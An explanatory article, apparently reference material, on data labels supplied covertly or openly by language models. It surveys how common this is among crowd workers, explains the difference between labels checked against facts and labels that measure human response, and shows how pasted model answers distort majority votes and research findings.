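# AI-Substituted Labels: Tasks With an External Ground Truth and Tasks That Measure Human Response

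## What a label measures and how AI comes to supply it

A label is a recorded answer to a set question about an item, such as whether a comment is offensive, which of two chatbot replies is better, or whether a photograph shows a stop sign. The person who answers is called a rater, and the quantity the answer should record is called the label's target. Universities and companies buy labels in bulk through online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, which offer people small paid tasks, or through firms that recruit contractors for AI developers.

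Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, anyone in this chain has been able to get the answer from a language model instead, in seconds and for almost nothing. An AI-substituted label is one that someone presents or uses as human although a language model produced some or all of its content. How much harm this does depends on the target, and therefore on what the buyer wanted the label for.

### What people use labels for

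The oldest major use of labels is to train classifiers, which are programs that sort items into categories. Raters label thousands of examples, and the program learns to predict how they would label new ones. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) lists relevance judgements, sentiment tagging and topic sorting as typical jobs for crowd workers. Data workers also label images, audio and video, and The Conversation's *An AI job boom?* (2026) lists banks, insurers, healthcare and defence agencies among their customers.

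A second use is training a model on human feedback. Raters score or compare a chatbot's replies, and the developer adjusts the model towards the replies they preferred. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI's contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the answers, partly on whether they are too sycophantic. Developers also need labels to test a finished system, either as judgments of its output or as answers to score it against. Social scientists use labels to study people, either by coding what they write or by asking them what they think.

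These uses overlap. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk et al., 2026) surveyed researchers about their experience with crowd workers. Of the 100 who had collected free text from these workers, 58 had done so to evaluate model outputs, 45 to code material for qualitative analysis, 38 to train models and 33 to run opinion surveys.

One person's answer can be unreliable, so buyers usually give the same item to several raters and combine their answers. For numerical ratings, they take the average. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) had two raters score survey responses from 1 to 5 for how likely it was that a model had written them, and treated a mean above 3 as grounds for suspicion. For categories, the common rule is a majority vote. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), five annotators read each quotation separately, and a tag entered the "ground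 truth" if three of the five chose it.

Both rules work best when raters err independently. Suppose five raters each get a yes-or-no question right 80% of the time, with unrelated mistakes. Their majority is then right about 94% of the time. Now suppose three of the five paste in the answer of a single model that is also right 80% of the time. Those three identical answers always form the majority, so accuracy drops back to 80%, while the dataset still lists five raters per item and shows more agreement than before. Substitution can therefore lower accuracy even when the model is as accurate as a person. A majority vote also discards the minority's answers, which does no harm if those answers were mistakes but loses information if the minority had a different reaction.

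### Three ways a model's answer gets in

First, a researcher or company may openly choose to have a model do the labelling. Velutharambath and colleagues did this on a small scale with 127 free-text answers to their own survey. Two of them read the answers for recurring themes, and they prompted an open-weight model, Qwen, to do the same. The model produced many near-duplicates and two themes that the team thought worth adding to its existing 26. The paper discloses the model's role, but a problem arises if someone later reuses such labels as though people had given them.

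In the second form, the buyer pays for a person's judgement, but the rater pastes in a model's without saying so. Contractors on OpenAI projects told Cox that this happens constantly and that it is the quickest way to lose the job. One shared a termination letter that cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, a company that supplies such contractors, said that its contracts forbid the use of language models and that it removes people who break the rule. These accounts come from a handful of people and can't be used to estimate how often it happens. In the most extreme covert use, an AI agent, a program that can operate a web browser on its own, fills in the whole form with almost no human involvement.

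In the third form, a person makes the decision after seeing a model's suggestion. Sometimes the buyer arranges this, and sometimes the rater asks a chatbot before answering. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* describes an interface of the first kind, which showed annotators tags from GPT-4 or Llama beneath each quotation for review, labeled "Suggested tags:" in one version and "Suggested tags from AI:" in another. In both cases a human made the final choice, though the suggestion may have influenced it. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* similarly distinguishes full delegation from partial mediation, and treats consulting a model as dangerous when it shapes how the person arrives at an answer and not just how they word it.

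### How common covert use is

Published figures run from 1% to over 80%. Much of the spread comes from where the researchers looked and what they counted.

The most often repeated estimate of how many crowd workers use a language model for their tasks, 33 to 46%, comes from *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023). The researchers paid Mechanical Turk workers a dollar to condense a medical abstract into about 100 words. They had trained a classifier to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries from ones people wrote for an earlier study, and they ran it on 46 new summaries from 44 workers. It classified 21 as synthetic when the cut-off was a 50% probability of machine authorship and 15 when the cut-off was 98%, which gives the range in the estimate. The sample is small, and the researchers chose the task partly because it is laborious for people and easy for a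 model. They said it was unclear whether the result would hold for other work.

About a month later, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) repeated the task with 168 people on Prolific and estimated that about a third used a language model. In a follow-up with 720 workers, asking them directly not to use a model and showing them the abstract as an image reduced the estimate from about 28% to 16%.

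By the summer of 2025, signs of AI use had become much more common on Mechanical Turk than on Prolific. Xu and Malkin ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy on both platforms. They flagged participants who copied question text and pasted in outside text, pasted an answer into every open question, or admitted to using a model. They flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. Two in five of the Mechanical Turk participants also came from closely related internet addresses, so that platform's figure may reflect a few coordinated operations more than the habits of ordinary raters.

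*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Guntuku, 2026) provides the newest and most direct evidence. It matched chat histories donated by weekly ChatGPT users on a research platform to 712,930 submissions across more than 127,000 studies, so it did not have to infer AI use from prose style or pasting. About 68% of these workers had used AI on a study at least once, but only 1% of submissions showed AI assistance, a share that did not detectably rise over more than three years. Just 5% of workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

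The 1% is the more relevant number for judging a dataset because it counts answers rather than people, but it is an average, and a dataset could have a much higher share of AI answers if one of the heavy users did much of the labelling. The chat histories may also understate AI use, since people who share them may be more scrupulous than those who refuse, and a ChatGPT history doesn't show the use of another company's model. Guntuku also found that workers who used AI almost always got paid, even where the instructions prohibited it, so a buyer's approval of the work is poor evidence that a person did it.

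Estimates of how many survey respondents are fully automated conflict. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a study led by Andrew Gordon of Prolific, covered 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and detected agents in 11 to 16% of cases on Mechanical Turk and in 1% or fewer on every other platform. Even the Mechanical Turk cases looked more like scripted bots than language models. Prolific paid for the study and built the detector. The political scientist Sean Westwood objected that nobody outside the firm can check the tool, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* used different tests and reports much higher rates. Between 6 and 41% of participants failed the tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people whom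 the researchers tested in person. Some of those who failed may have been people using a chatbot or not paying attention. The gap between the two studies remains unexplained.

Nearly all of this concerns writing, and it does not carry over directly to labels that raters give by ticking a box. The incentive is different, because a model saves several minutes on a 100-word summary but may save nothing on a click. Consistent with this, people in Gordon's study used models mainly for open-ended or difficult items. But it is also much harder to check whether a model supplied a tick, since a tick has no prose style and leaves no pasted text.

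In Xu and Malkin's study, the participants suspected of using a model did worse than the others on a multiple-choice comprehension question (67% correct, against 91%), although all three commercial models that Xu and Malkin tried got it right. They guess that these participants pasted in a model's written answers and carelessly clicked through the rest themselves, but they could not confirm it. The closest thing to a rate for tick-box answers is Guntuku's finding that half of the assisted submissions, or roughly one in 200 of all submissions, involved bounded responses (answers that are not open-ended). It would be unwise to apply this rate to AI-training work, where the tasks, the pay and the people are different.

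Researchers fairly often notice crowdworkers using models. Velutharambath and colleagues collected 155 usable survey responses between August 2025 and March 2026, mostly from people who study language processing. Nine respondents admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey. Of the 100 who had crowdsourced free text, 44 had observed workers using models. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience of crowdsourcing. These figures cover researchers who noticed model use, not the labels affected, and people worried about the problem were probably more likely to respond.

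How the 44 handled suspect answers affects anyone who later uses their data. More than half excluded those answers, but 13.6% kept them with no special treatment. Nearly two-thirds had treated unusually fast completion as a warning sign. That sign looks doubtful given Xu and Malkin's finding that suspected model users took a median of ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, though the difference was not statistically significant.

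The survey also asked when model use by crowd workers would be acceptable, and 120 people gave a substantive answer. Fourteen said never, often arguing that a researcher who is content with a model's output can use the model directly. Ten accepted it for factual tasks, where the answer does not depend on who gives it. Others accepted it for polishing language or in studies of model use.

### Reliability and construct validity

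Whether a model has spoiled a dataset can depend on what the researcher wants to use it for. In the Prolific experiment's summarising task, the summaries that the classifier marked as synthetic kept more of the essential keywords than the others did (40% against 31%), which would suit a researcher who wanted good summaries. But the task came from an earlier study of how information gets lost when people retell what they have read, and a machine's summary is useless for studying that, even if it is better.

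In measurement theory, reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements agree, and construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the concept its users say it captures. If an employer measured applicants' honesty by their shoe size, two clerks with the same gauge would get the same figure every time, so the measure would be very reliable, but it would have no validity. Similarly, a language model's giving the same label on every run shows only that the label is reliable. Labels from humans aren't necessarily valid either. One contractor told Cox that they either chose between model outputs at random or picked the worst one on purpose.

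Validity is harder to establish because the concept often can't be observed directly. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) considered attributes such as anxiety, for which no single outcome is an agreed standard. They proposed testing the measure and the theory together. The theory predicts how anxiety relates to other things, and if test scores follow the predicted pattern, that is evidence that the test measures anxiety.

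In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) held that a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. They rejected a pattern of correlations as the criterion for validity. Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, applied validity theory to computer systems. They argued that many disputes over a system's fairness are really about a mismatch between an unobservable construct, such as a defendant's risk of reoffending, and the data that stand in for it.

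The causal account is the stricter one for AI labels. When the question is whether a photograph shows a stop sign, the sign affects the pixels and the pixels affect the answer, and either a person or a model can give that answer. When the question is whether a comment offends the rater, an honest rater's answer depends on the rater's own reaction. A model's answer depends instead on the comment and on what other people wrote about other comments. It may still correlate with what people would have said. Cronbach and Meehl would count that correlation as evidence that the model's answers are valid, while Borsboom and his colleagues would want to know what produced it.

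Something other than the raters' answers, such as a document, an outcome or a test, determines whether a fact label is correct, so a model's answer may be as good as a person's or better. A response label is meant to measure how people react, feel, judge or fare, which a model's answer does not measure.

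## Deciding whether a label stands for a fact or for a human response

A stop sign clearly calls for a fact label, and a rater's own reaction to a joke for a response label. Many of the labels that people buy are harder to place. "Toxic", "harmful", "angry" and "clear" could each describe a text or its effect on somebody, and "violates our policy" doesn't quite describe either. Four questions sort most labels:

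1. Could every rater agree and still be wrong?
2. What, apart from asking people, would show the correct answer?
3. Would the correct answer change if the buyer asked a different population?
4. Does it matter who gives the answer?

The idea behind the question about agreement goes back to Plato's *Euthyphro*. Socrates and Euthyphro both accept that the gods love all pious acts and no others, but Socrates thinks the gods love these acts because they are pious, while Euthyphro thinks the acts are pious because the gods love them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* explains that the philosopher Crispin Wright uses this contrast to separate qualities like shape, which an object has whatever anyone thinks, from qualities like colour, which arguably depend on how observers judge it. Labels divide in much the same way. A hundred raters can all misread a blurred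 road sign, but if a hundred people sincerely report that a comment offends them, there is no further fact about whether it does that they could all have missed.

Wright counts only judgements that people form in good conditions, such as decent light, normal eyesight and full attention. Labels need the same restriction, because raters who click without reading can all be wrong about what would have offended them.

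On its own, the question about agreement would misplace an important group of labels. Suppose twenty readers agree that the writer of a post was angry, when in fact she was sad. All twenty were wrong, so the question would group her emotion with the road sign. The two differ in how the buyer could find the correct answer. Someone can go to the junction and look at the sign, but the obvious way to learn what the writer felt is to ask her. A good answer to the question about checks is a document, an outcome or a test. The check may be expensive, and nobody has to carry it out, but it must be definite enough that the buyer would correct the labels if it contradicted them.

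The question about populations needs care, because people everywhere may react alike even when a label measures their response. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of eight countries in which people differed widely on how harmful sexually explicit language is, but everywhere saw support for mass murder as very harmful. The label for support for mass murder is still a response label, because if researchers found a ninth country where people did not see it as harmful, the correct value for that country would be different.

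Whether a model can replace human raters depends most directly on who has to give the answer. If any competent rater could give it, a sufficiently accurate model can too. If the answer has to come from a member of some group, or from one particular person, a model can at best predict it. Velutharambath and colleagues accordingly recommend restricting model use in studies of attitudes, personality or experience, and wherever cultural or demographic differences matter to the research question.

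### Four cases

Whether a program runs is the simplest example of a fact that can be checked independently of the raters. Running the program will show if they are all wrong, and it doesn't matter which country they come from or whether they are people. A buyer who suspects that a model supplied the labels can run a sample of the programs and count the incorrect labels.

Applying a written rule comes close to this. When raters decide whether a post violates a platform's policy, all of them can misread the policy, and users' opinions don't determine what it prohibits. Labels can be checked against the policy's text and, where the text is unclear, a ruling from whoever wrote it. In the process described in OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation*, policy experts label a small "golden set" of examples, and GPT-4 labels the same examples from the written policy without seeing their answers.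 The experts then examine the discrepancies, which may lead them to clarify the policy. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) also treats policy specialists' labels as the standard. Measured against those labels, its language model's accuracy was within about 3.2% of human reviewers' accuracy.

A rule may not decide every case. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), models applied the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky and sometimes disagreed about whether a post was rude or safe. Human annotators who reviewed these disagreements agreed on the better decision in only 40% of cases. Some of those posts may have no correct label until someone at Bluesky rules on them.

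The moderation benchmark in *RuleSafe-VL* (2026) excludes cases that remained ambiguous after expert review. Two models judged every case twice, and experts reviewed any case with a disagreement. The remaining labels are clean, but a model's score on them doesn't show a platform how the model would handle the excluded posts. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) suggests a safeguard that takes less work: annotators record the guideline behind each label, so a second person can check whether it applies.

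Offensiveness is a different case because the label measures a population's response. The correct value is a distribution. For example, perhaps 30% of adults in one country find a comment offensive and 55% in another. Nobody is mistaken merely for being in the minority, but the sampling can go wrong. Many datasets sample poorly even if every rater is human, because three or five raters can't establish what a country thinks of a comment. Röttger and colleagues say that a representative picture takes dozens or even hundreds of raters per item. They cite one project that collected toxicity labels from 641 people, but for only 15 items.

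The remaining case is a person's report of their own state, where only that person's answer counts. Other people often guess it badly. For *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026) collected 7,200 social media posts from 1,101 authors, who labelled the emotion they had felt about an event and the emotion they had expressed in the post. For 1,440 of the posts, three readers each tried to guess the author's answers.

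The researchers scored the labels for expressed emotion with F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and wrongly named emotions. Readers' labels averaged 0.57 against one another's but scored only 0.47 against the author's. Combining the three readers' labels by majority vote raised the score against the author's to 0.48. A buyer who judged accuracy by agreement among readers would therefore overestimate how well the labels captured what the author meant to express.

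Li, Zhou and colleagues (*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, 2025) ran a similar comparison that also included five language models. They asked 123 people to label the emotions in 729 posts those people had written. Measured against the writers' labels, the models scored 0.40. Human annotators who shared the writer's age group, gender and race scored 0.32, and annotators who differed on at least two of these scored 0.28. The models did better because they caught more of the emotions the writer had listed. Their precision, the share of the emotions they named that the writer had also named, was no higher than that of the annotators who resembled the writer.

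Both studies scored guesses about what a post expressed, which may differ from what its author felt. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) compared participants' labels for their own emotions in customer service conversations with those of outside annotators. Agreement was 0.21 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. When participants reported relief, for example, the annotators were more likely to see gratitude. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (2026), models trained on observers' labels performed worse when tested against speakers' own reports.

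If a buyer treats readers' guesses as a record of what writers felt, the dataset has a validity problem whether or not a model produced any of the labels. Based on Li and colleagues' results, replacing the readers with a model might slightly reduce the error, but the dataset would still lack a record of what the writers felt.

### Applying a rule and giving a view

Raters can label the same post by applying a written rule or by recording their own reaction, and buyers often fail to choose between the two. Röttger and colleagues call these approaches prescriptive and descriptive labelling. In prescriptive labelling, the buyer writes guidelines that encode one view, and raters apply it regardless of their own. In descriptive labelling, the buyer asks raters for their own views and wants to preserve the differences between them. A platform training a filter to enforce its policy needs prescriptive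 labels, while a researcher studying which groups find which comments hateful needs descriptive ones.

When raters disagree under prescriptive labelling, either someone misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are inadequate, and the buyer can fix both problems. Under descriptive labelling, disagreement may reflect a real difference in views or a careless mistake, and the buyer can't tell which from the labels alone. High agreement is therefore a reasonable, if imperfect, sign of quality in a prescriptive dataset, but in a descriptive one it shows only that raters responded alike or that several of them pasted in the same model's answer.

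A prescriptive label is correct if it follows the written rule, so a buyer can score a model's labels against the rule author's. The rule itself isn't neutral, because someone had to decide which view to write down, and Röttger and colleagues warn that this can leave out marginalised people. Using human labellers instead of a model would not solve this problem, because they would apply the same rule.

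Röttger and colleagues gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 annotators. The first group was asked "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?", and its agreement was only 0.20 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The second group was given detailed guidelines and asked "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", and its agreement was 0.78. The control group was asked the same question as the second group but given only a short definition of hate speech, and its agreement was 0.15. The control group also disagreed on much the same posts as the first group, which suggests that its members were answering from personal feeling too. A dataset can therefore consist largely of response labels even when its annotators were asked to apply criteria.

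### Sorting eleven labels

The table applies the four questions to some common labels. Several would move if the buyer defined the target differently.

| Label | Case | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whether code runs | Fact with an independent check | Anyone can run it in a stated environment and see. |
| The party a tweet's author belongs to | Fact with an independent check | A membership or registration record shows it. The party the author feels closest to would be a report of their own state. |
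| Whether a political statement is true | Fact with an independent check | Documents, statistics or recordings can contradict every rater. |
| Whether a post violates a policy | Application of a written rule | The policy's text governs, and its author settles disputes. |
| Whether a comment is offensive | Response of a population | It offends some groups more than others, and no document shows which. |
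| Perceived harm of a comment | Response of a population | The target is what people believe about the comment. |
| Actual harm from a comment | Fact, or a person's own state | An injury or a lost job leaves records. For distress, the person's own account counts. |
| The emotion a writer felt | A person's own state | All readers can be wrong, and the writer is the one to ask. |
| The emotion readers perceive | Response of a population | Readers' impressions are the target, even if they misjudge the writer. |
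| Ease of understanding | Response of a population | A text that is easy for specialists may be hard for everyone else. |
| How much a viewer liked a film | A person's own state | Another viewer's opinion can't correct it. |

Perceived and actual harm need separate rows because either can occur without the other. Readers may all judge a post dangerous although it hurt nobody, and medical advice that looks harmless can injure someone who follows it. A buyer who wants to know about injuries can't learn about them from ratings of how harmful a text seems, whether people or AI models give the ratings. Helpfulness also needs more than one row because some parts of it are facts and others are human responses.

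A label for how easy a text is to understand stands for a human response. A computer can count long words and subordinate clauses, but those counts are useful only for predicting how easily people will understand the text. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) treats clarity as one part of the reading experience and measures it by asking people to compare pairs of texts. A comprehension test would be a stricter measure than a rating, but it would also require human readers.

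Testing whether a model's answers look like a person's doesn't replace this sorting. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* describes such a test, which replaces one human rater at a time with a model and measures whether agreement within the group stays about the same. The model blended in on film ratings but not on ratings of political statements. Using these results to decide where to substitute the model would mean having it rate films it never watched but not statements that somebody could check. The model may have stood out on the political statements because it was less accurate than the people or because it was more accurate, and a measure of agreement can't distinguish the two. For those statements, the test also only failed to show that the model was equivalent to a human rater, which is different from showing that it wasn't.

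### The wording of the question

A buyer can't classify a label just by reading the question on the rater's screen. "Is this comment offensive?" could mean whether the comment breaks a site's rule against offensive language, whether it offends the rater, or whether it would offend most people in some group. In the hate speech experiment, the control group gave personal views when the question was about criteria. Raters can also make the opposite mistake, giving the answer they think the buyer's rule requires when the buyer wanted their own.

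Even questions that seem purely factual depend on their purpose. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) made up four simple rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for an apartment building and a comment policy for an online forum. Each rule prohibited three features, such as a high sugar content in a meal. One group of raters said only whether each feature was present, and the researchers counted an item as a violation if a rater saw any of the three. Another group read the rule and said whether the item broke it. Each group rated 2,000 items per rule, with 20 raters per item.

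People who only reported features produced more violations than people who judged the rule directly, although the two methods should logically give the same result. The share of raters whose answers amounted to a violation differed between the groups by about 10 percentage points on average for clothing and comments and by 20 for meals and pets. The difference remained when the people reporting features knew the purpose of the features, for example that the clothes were for an office or school. Classifiers that the researchers trained on the feature labels also found more violations than the people who judged the rule directly. A buyer who wants to know whether something breaks a rule should therefore ask that question directly, whether the labels come from people or models.

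The same question can produce either kind of label, depending on how the answer is used. "What is the capital of Australia?" has a correct answer, Canberra, which anyone can look up. If a company needs an answer key for a quiz, the answer is a fact label and a model can supply it. If a researcher asks 500 people the question to find out how many know the capital, each answer is a response label because it records what one person knows. A participant who sincerely answers "Sydney" has given the researcher good data. If a participant pastes in "Canberra" from a chatbot, the answer matches the key but spoils the data, because it doesn't show whether the participant knew it.

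Survey researchers likewise use comprehension questions to learn whether a participant has read the text. Human baselines, the human test scores that developers compare with a model's score, work the same way. If participants secretly consult a model, the baseline partly measures that model, and it may look better because the answers are correct. The buyer should therefore apply the four questions to the target, not to the question that the rater sees.

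### Two objections to the distinction

A critic could point out that response labels also record facts. If 40% of a country's adults find a comment offensive, a newspaper that reports 70% is wrong, whatever anyone believes about the figure. In *Social Ontology*, Searle (2006) calls a statement epistemically objective if people can establish its truth independently of observers' attitudes, as they can with "Rembrandt was born in 1606". He calls pains and emotions ontologically subjective because they exist only insofar as someone experiences them. Searle argues that people can have objective knowledge of things whose existence depends on human attitudes, and that the social sciences would otherwise be impossible.

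He is right, so nobody should dismiss response labels as mere opinion. Predicting response rates is also a legitimate task, because a model's prediction of the 40% can be accurate or inaccurate. But verifying the 40% requires asking a sample of those adults or observing their reactions, neither of which is needed to verify that a program runs.

A label can depend on human attitudes in general and still be a fact label, as long as a document or a test decides the individual case. In one of Searle's examples, a twenty-dollar bill is money only because people accept it as money. A cashier who doubts a particular bill can still check it by examining it, without asking other people's opinions. Party membership also depends on human conventions, but a record can show who is a member.

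The other objection is that most "ground truth" consists of human labels anyway. To label a road sign, buyers usually ask several people and take the majority answer, as they would for offensiveness, rather than visit the junction to check. For content moderation, where raters may legitimately disagree, *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) proposes separating the items raters agree on from those they don't, and judging a model on the disputed items by how well it matches the spread of human answers.

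This objection shows that buyers can't tell from the name "ground truth" what kind of label a dataset holds. It also gives them a reason to distrust the reference standard, since people make mistakes about facts. However, calling an answer a mistake presupposes something that could correct it. If the majority labels a photograph as a stop sign and a visit to the junction shows an advertisement, the buyer changes the label. If the majority of a well-drawn sample finds a comment offensive, no outside check could overturn that result, and the buyer could only ask more people or draw a better sample. Sorting items by agreement, as *Rethinking Ground Truth* does, can't replace asking whether anything could correct the label. Readers may all agree about a writer's emotion and be wrong, and when raters disagree about a fact, some of them may still be right.

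Some labels are still hard to classify. Balagopalan and colleagues observe that there is often no ground truth about what counts as dehumanising speech, and that legal systems settle such disputes by procedure, for instance by requiring a unanimous jury. Anyone can look up what the jury decided, so "the jury found a violation" is a fact label. But the procedure provides no independent check on whether the jury was right.

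When a buyer can't describe how to check a label independently, it is safer to treat it as a response label. If the label actually stands for a fact, the buyer has paid for unnecessary human raters. The opposite mistake replaces people's reactions with a model's answers, and without a check, the buyer may never notice.

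## Judging AI labels where there is a fact to check against

A buyer of fact labels needs correct answers, and has little other reason to care whether a person or a model supplied them. Substitution is harmless, and may even improve the data, when three conditions hold:

1. The model is at least as accurate as the rater, or the combination of raters, that it replaces.
2. Its errors are unrelated to anything the buyer will use the labels to study.
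3. Some check that doesn't depend on the model remains.

Suppose a historian pays people to copy birth years from scanned parish registers, and some of them use a model to do it. The historian loses nothing if the model misreads fewer years than they would have, its error rate is about the same in every parish, and a colleague can still consult the scans. But if the model makes more errors on one priest's handwriting, comparisons between his parish and the others could mislead, even though fewer years are wrong overall. Running the same model again would not be enough of a check, because it would probably repeat its mistakes. Having a person review the model's answers only partly helps, because raters often fail to correct wrong suggestions.

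### Pasted answers in a majority vote

The condition about accuracy is harder to apply than it looks, because buyers usually combine several raters' answers. Suppose five raters answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 75% of the time, and they err independently. Their majority is right 89.6% of the time. Real raters would do somewhat worse, because a hard item tends to mislead several of them at once. If three of the five paste in one model's answer, as in the earlier example, that answer is always the majority. The labels then get worse if the model is right 88% of the time and better if it is right 95% of the time, even though in both cases the model is far more accurate than any rater it replaced.

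The majority's accuracy also depends on how many raters paste in the model's answer. If only one of the five raters uses the 88% model, and the model's errors are unrelated to the other raters' errors, the majority is right 92.4% of the time. This is more accurate than both the majority of the original five raters and the model alone.

Substitution also changes how likely the majority is to be right when a vote is close. The table gives this probability for each possible split.

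| Vote | Five independent raters | Three copies of a model that is right 88% of the time | Three copies of a model that is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 99.6% | 98.5% | 99.4% |
| 4–1 | 96.4% | 88.0% | 95.0% |
| 3–2 | 75.0% | 44.9% | 67.9% |
| All votes | 89.6% | 88.0% | 95.0% |

Buyers often treat a 3–2 vote as the sign of a hard item and send it to an expert. This works well with independent raters, because 85% of the majority's mistakes occur on 3–2 votes. When three of the five raters paste a model's answers, only 56% do, with either of the two models. Those three agree even on hard items, so the vote is 3–2 only when both of the other raters disagree with them. If all five raters paste the same model's answers, no vote is split and no item is sent to an expert.

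This can cancel out the benefit of a better model. Suppose the expert always gets the 3–2 items right. Then 1.6% of the independent raters' labels are wrong, compared with 2.2% of the labels that rely on the 95% model. The expert reviews only a quarter as many items in the second case, so a buyer might reasonably accept the slightly worse data. But that should be the buyer's decision, which requires knowing about the pasting.

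### What the early comparisons used as truth

Two studies from 2023 did much to popularise the idea that language models label text better than crowd workers. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Mechanical Turk workers the same written instructions for labelling 6,183 tweets and news articles. The tasks included deciding whether a text was about content moderation, what its topic was, and whether it favoured repealing Section 230, an American law central to content moderation. The model was on average about 25 percentage points more accurate than the workers, and cost about a thirtieth as much.

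"Accuracy" here meant agreement with trained political science students, measured only on texts that two students had labeled the same way. This makes the reference answers more trustworthy but leaves out many of the hard cases. The students agreed on about 79% of texts on average, so the accuracy figures exclude roughly a fifth. The model probably did worse on those texts, since it also did worse on tasks where the students agreed less.

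A model that outperforms crowd workers is not necessarily accurate. When labeling whether a text was relevant, GPT-3.5 matched the students on between 59% and 83% of texts, depending on the dataset. Two runs of the model matched each other far more often, giving the same label 91% of the time at the default setting and 97% at a less random setting.

Törnberg (2023), in *ChatGPT-4 Outperforms Experts and Crowd Workers in Annotating Political Twitter Messages*, used a better source of truth, the public record of politicians' party membership. He asked GPT-4 to guess the author's party for each of 500 tweets that US senators had posted in the two months before the 2020 election. Two political scientists and ten crowd workers per tweet did the same. GPT-4 was more accurate than any individual and more accurate than the crowd's most common answer. Pita (2026), in *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?*,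 a critique of language models as coders of text, gives GPT-4's accuracy as 93%.

The party record rules out the worry that the model merely shared the raters' opinions, but the result has other limits. The political scientists were not specialists in US politics. The tweets were also posted before GPT-4's training data ended, so that data may have included some of them along with their authors' names. If GPT-4 recalled those tweets, its labels for them would still be correct, but 93% would be a poor guide to how it would do on new ones. All the raters, including GPT-4, also guessed "Democrat" too often, so even these labels would be risky in a study that compared the parties.

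*If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4*, by He, Huang and colleagues (2024), argued that such studies had tested crowd workers unfairly, because a competent buyer checks labels as they come in, drops careless workers and combines the answers of the rest. He, Huang and colleagues took these steps with 415 workers, who sorted 3,177 segments of scientific abstracts by their role, such as background, method or finding. To keep GPT-4 from relying on recall, they used only papers from 2022 or later. They collected 20 labels per segment through each of two interfaces and tried eight methods of combining them.

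The best crowd result was 81.5%, against 83.6% for GPT-4, a gap of two points rather than 25. When the researchers added GPT-4's labels to the crowd labels from the better-designed interface, two of the eight methods reached 87.5% and 87.0%, higher than either the crowd or GPT-4 alone. The crowd was better at recognising findings and GPT-4 was better at everything else, so combining their labels could correct some of the errors in each set. A dataset with some model labels can therefore be more accurate than a purely human one, provided that the buyer knows which labels came from the model.

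Much more capable models have since replaced all of these, so the margins from 2023 and 2024 are a poor guide to how accurate a current model would be. The content moderation study from 2026 mentioned earlier, in which a model came within about 3.2% of human reviewers' accuracy, is a better guide for labels that apply a written policy. *FriendBench* (2026) applies Törnberg's approach to audio and video as well as text. People and models judge whether the two people in a recorded conversation had met before or were meeting for the first time. Each clip has 25 to 35 human ratings, so models can be compared with a crowd as well as with individuals.

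Better models make it more likely that the condition about accuracy holds. They don't guarantee the other two.

### Accurate labels that produce wrong findings

Suppose a researcher compares two groups of 1,000 interviews, and 10% of each group mention a certain theme. One model mislabels 10% of the interviews that mention the theme and 10% of those that don't, in both groups. It therefore reports the theme in 18% of each group, which is too high, but the researcher still correctly concludes that the groups don't differ. Another model labels 97% of the interviews correctly, but all 60 of its errors are false positives in the second group. It reports the theme in 10% of the first group and 16% of the second, so the researcher wrongly concludes that the groups differ, even though these labels are more accurate.

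Evenly spread errors also distort results. If the true rates were 10% and 20%, the 90% model's labels would give 18% and 26%, which understates the gap but preserves its direction. A larger sample would make that direction clearer, whereas with the other model it would only make a false finding look more certain.

Structured error is labelling error that varies with a feature of the items or people under study. It also affects toxicity labels, but the most detailed example here comes from interviews. In *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023) used 2,407 interviews in which Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh and their Bangladeshi hosts talked about their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists had coded 789 of the interviews, marking each answer for themes such as religious aspirations or low educational ambition.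 The researchers gave ChatGPT and two versions of Meta's Llama 2 a written definition and four worked examples for each of 19 codes, then compared the models' coding with the sociologists'.

ChatGPT, the best of the three, was right on 90.9% of decisions by this standard, but most of the codes are rare, so a program that never applied them would also score highly. Its average F1, which ignores cases where a code is correctly absent, was only 0.41. It also applied most codes too often, some much more so than others. As a result, secular aspirations were about three times as common as religious ones in ChatGPT's coding, compared with 1.2 times in the sociologists'.

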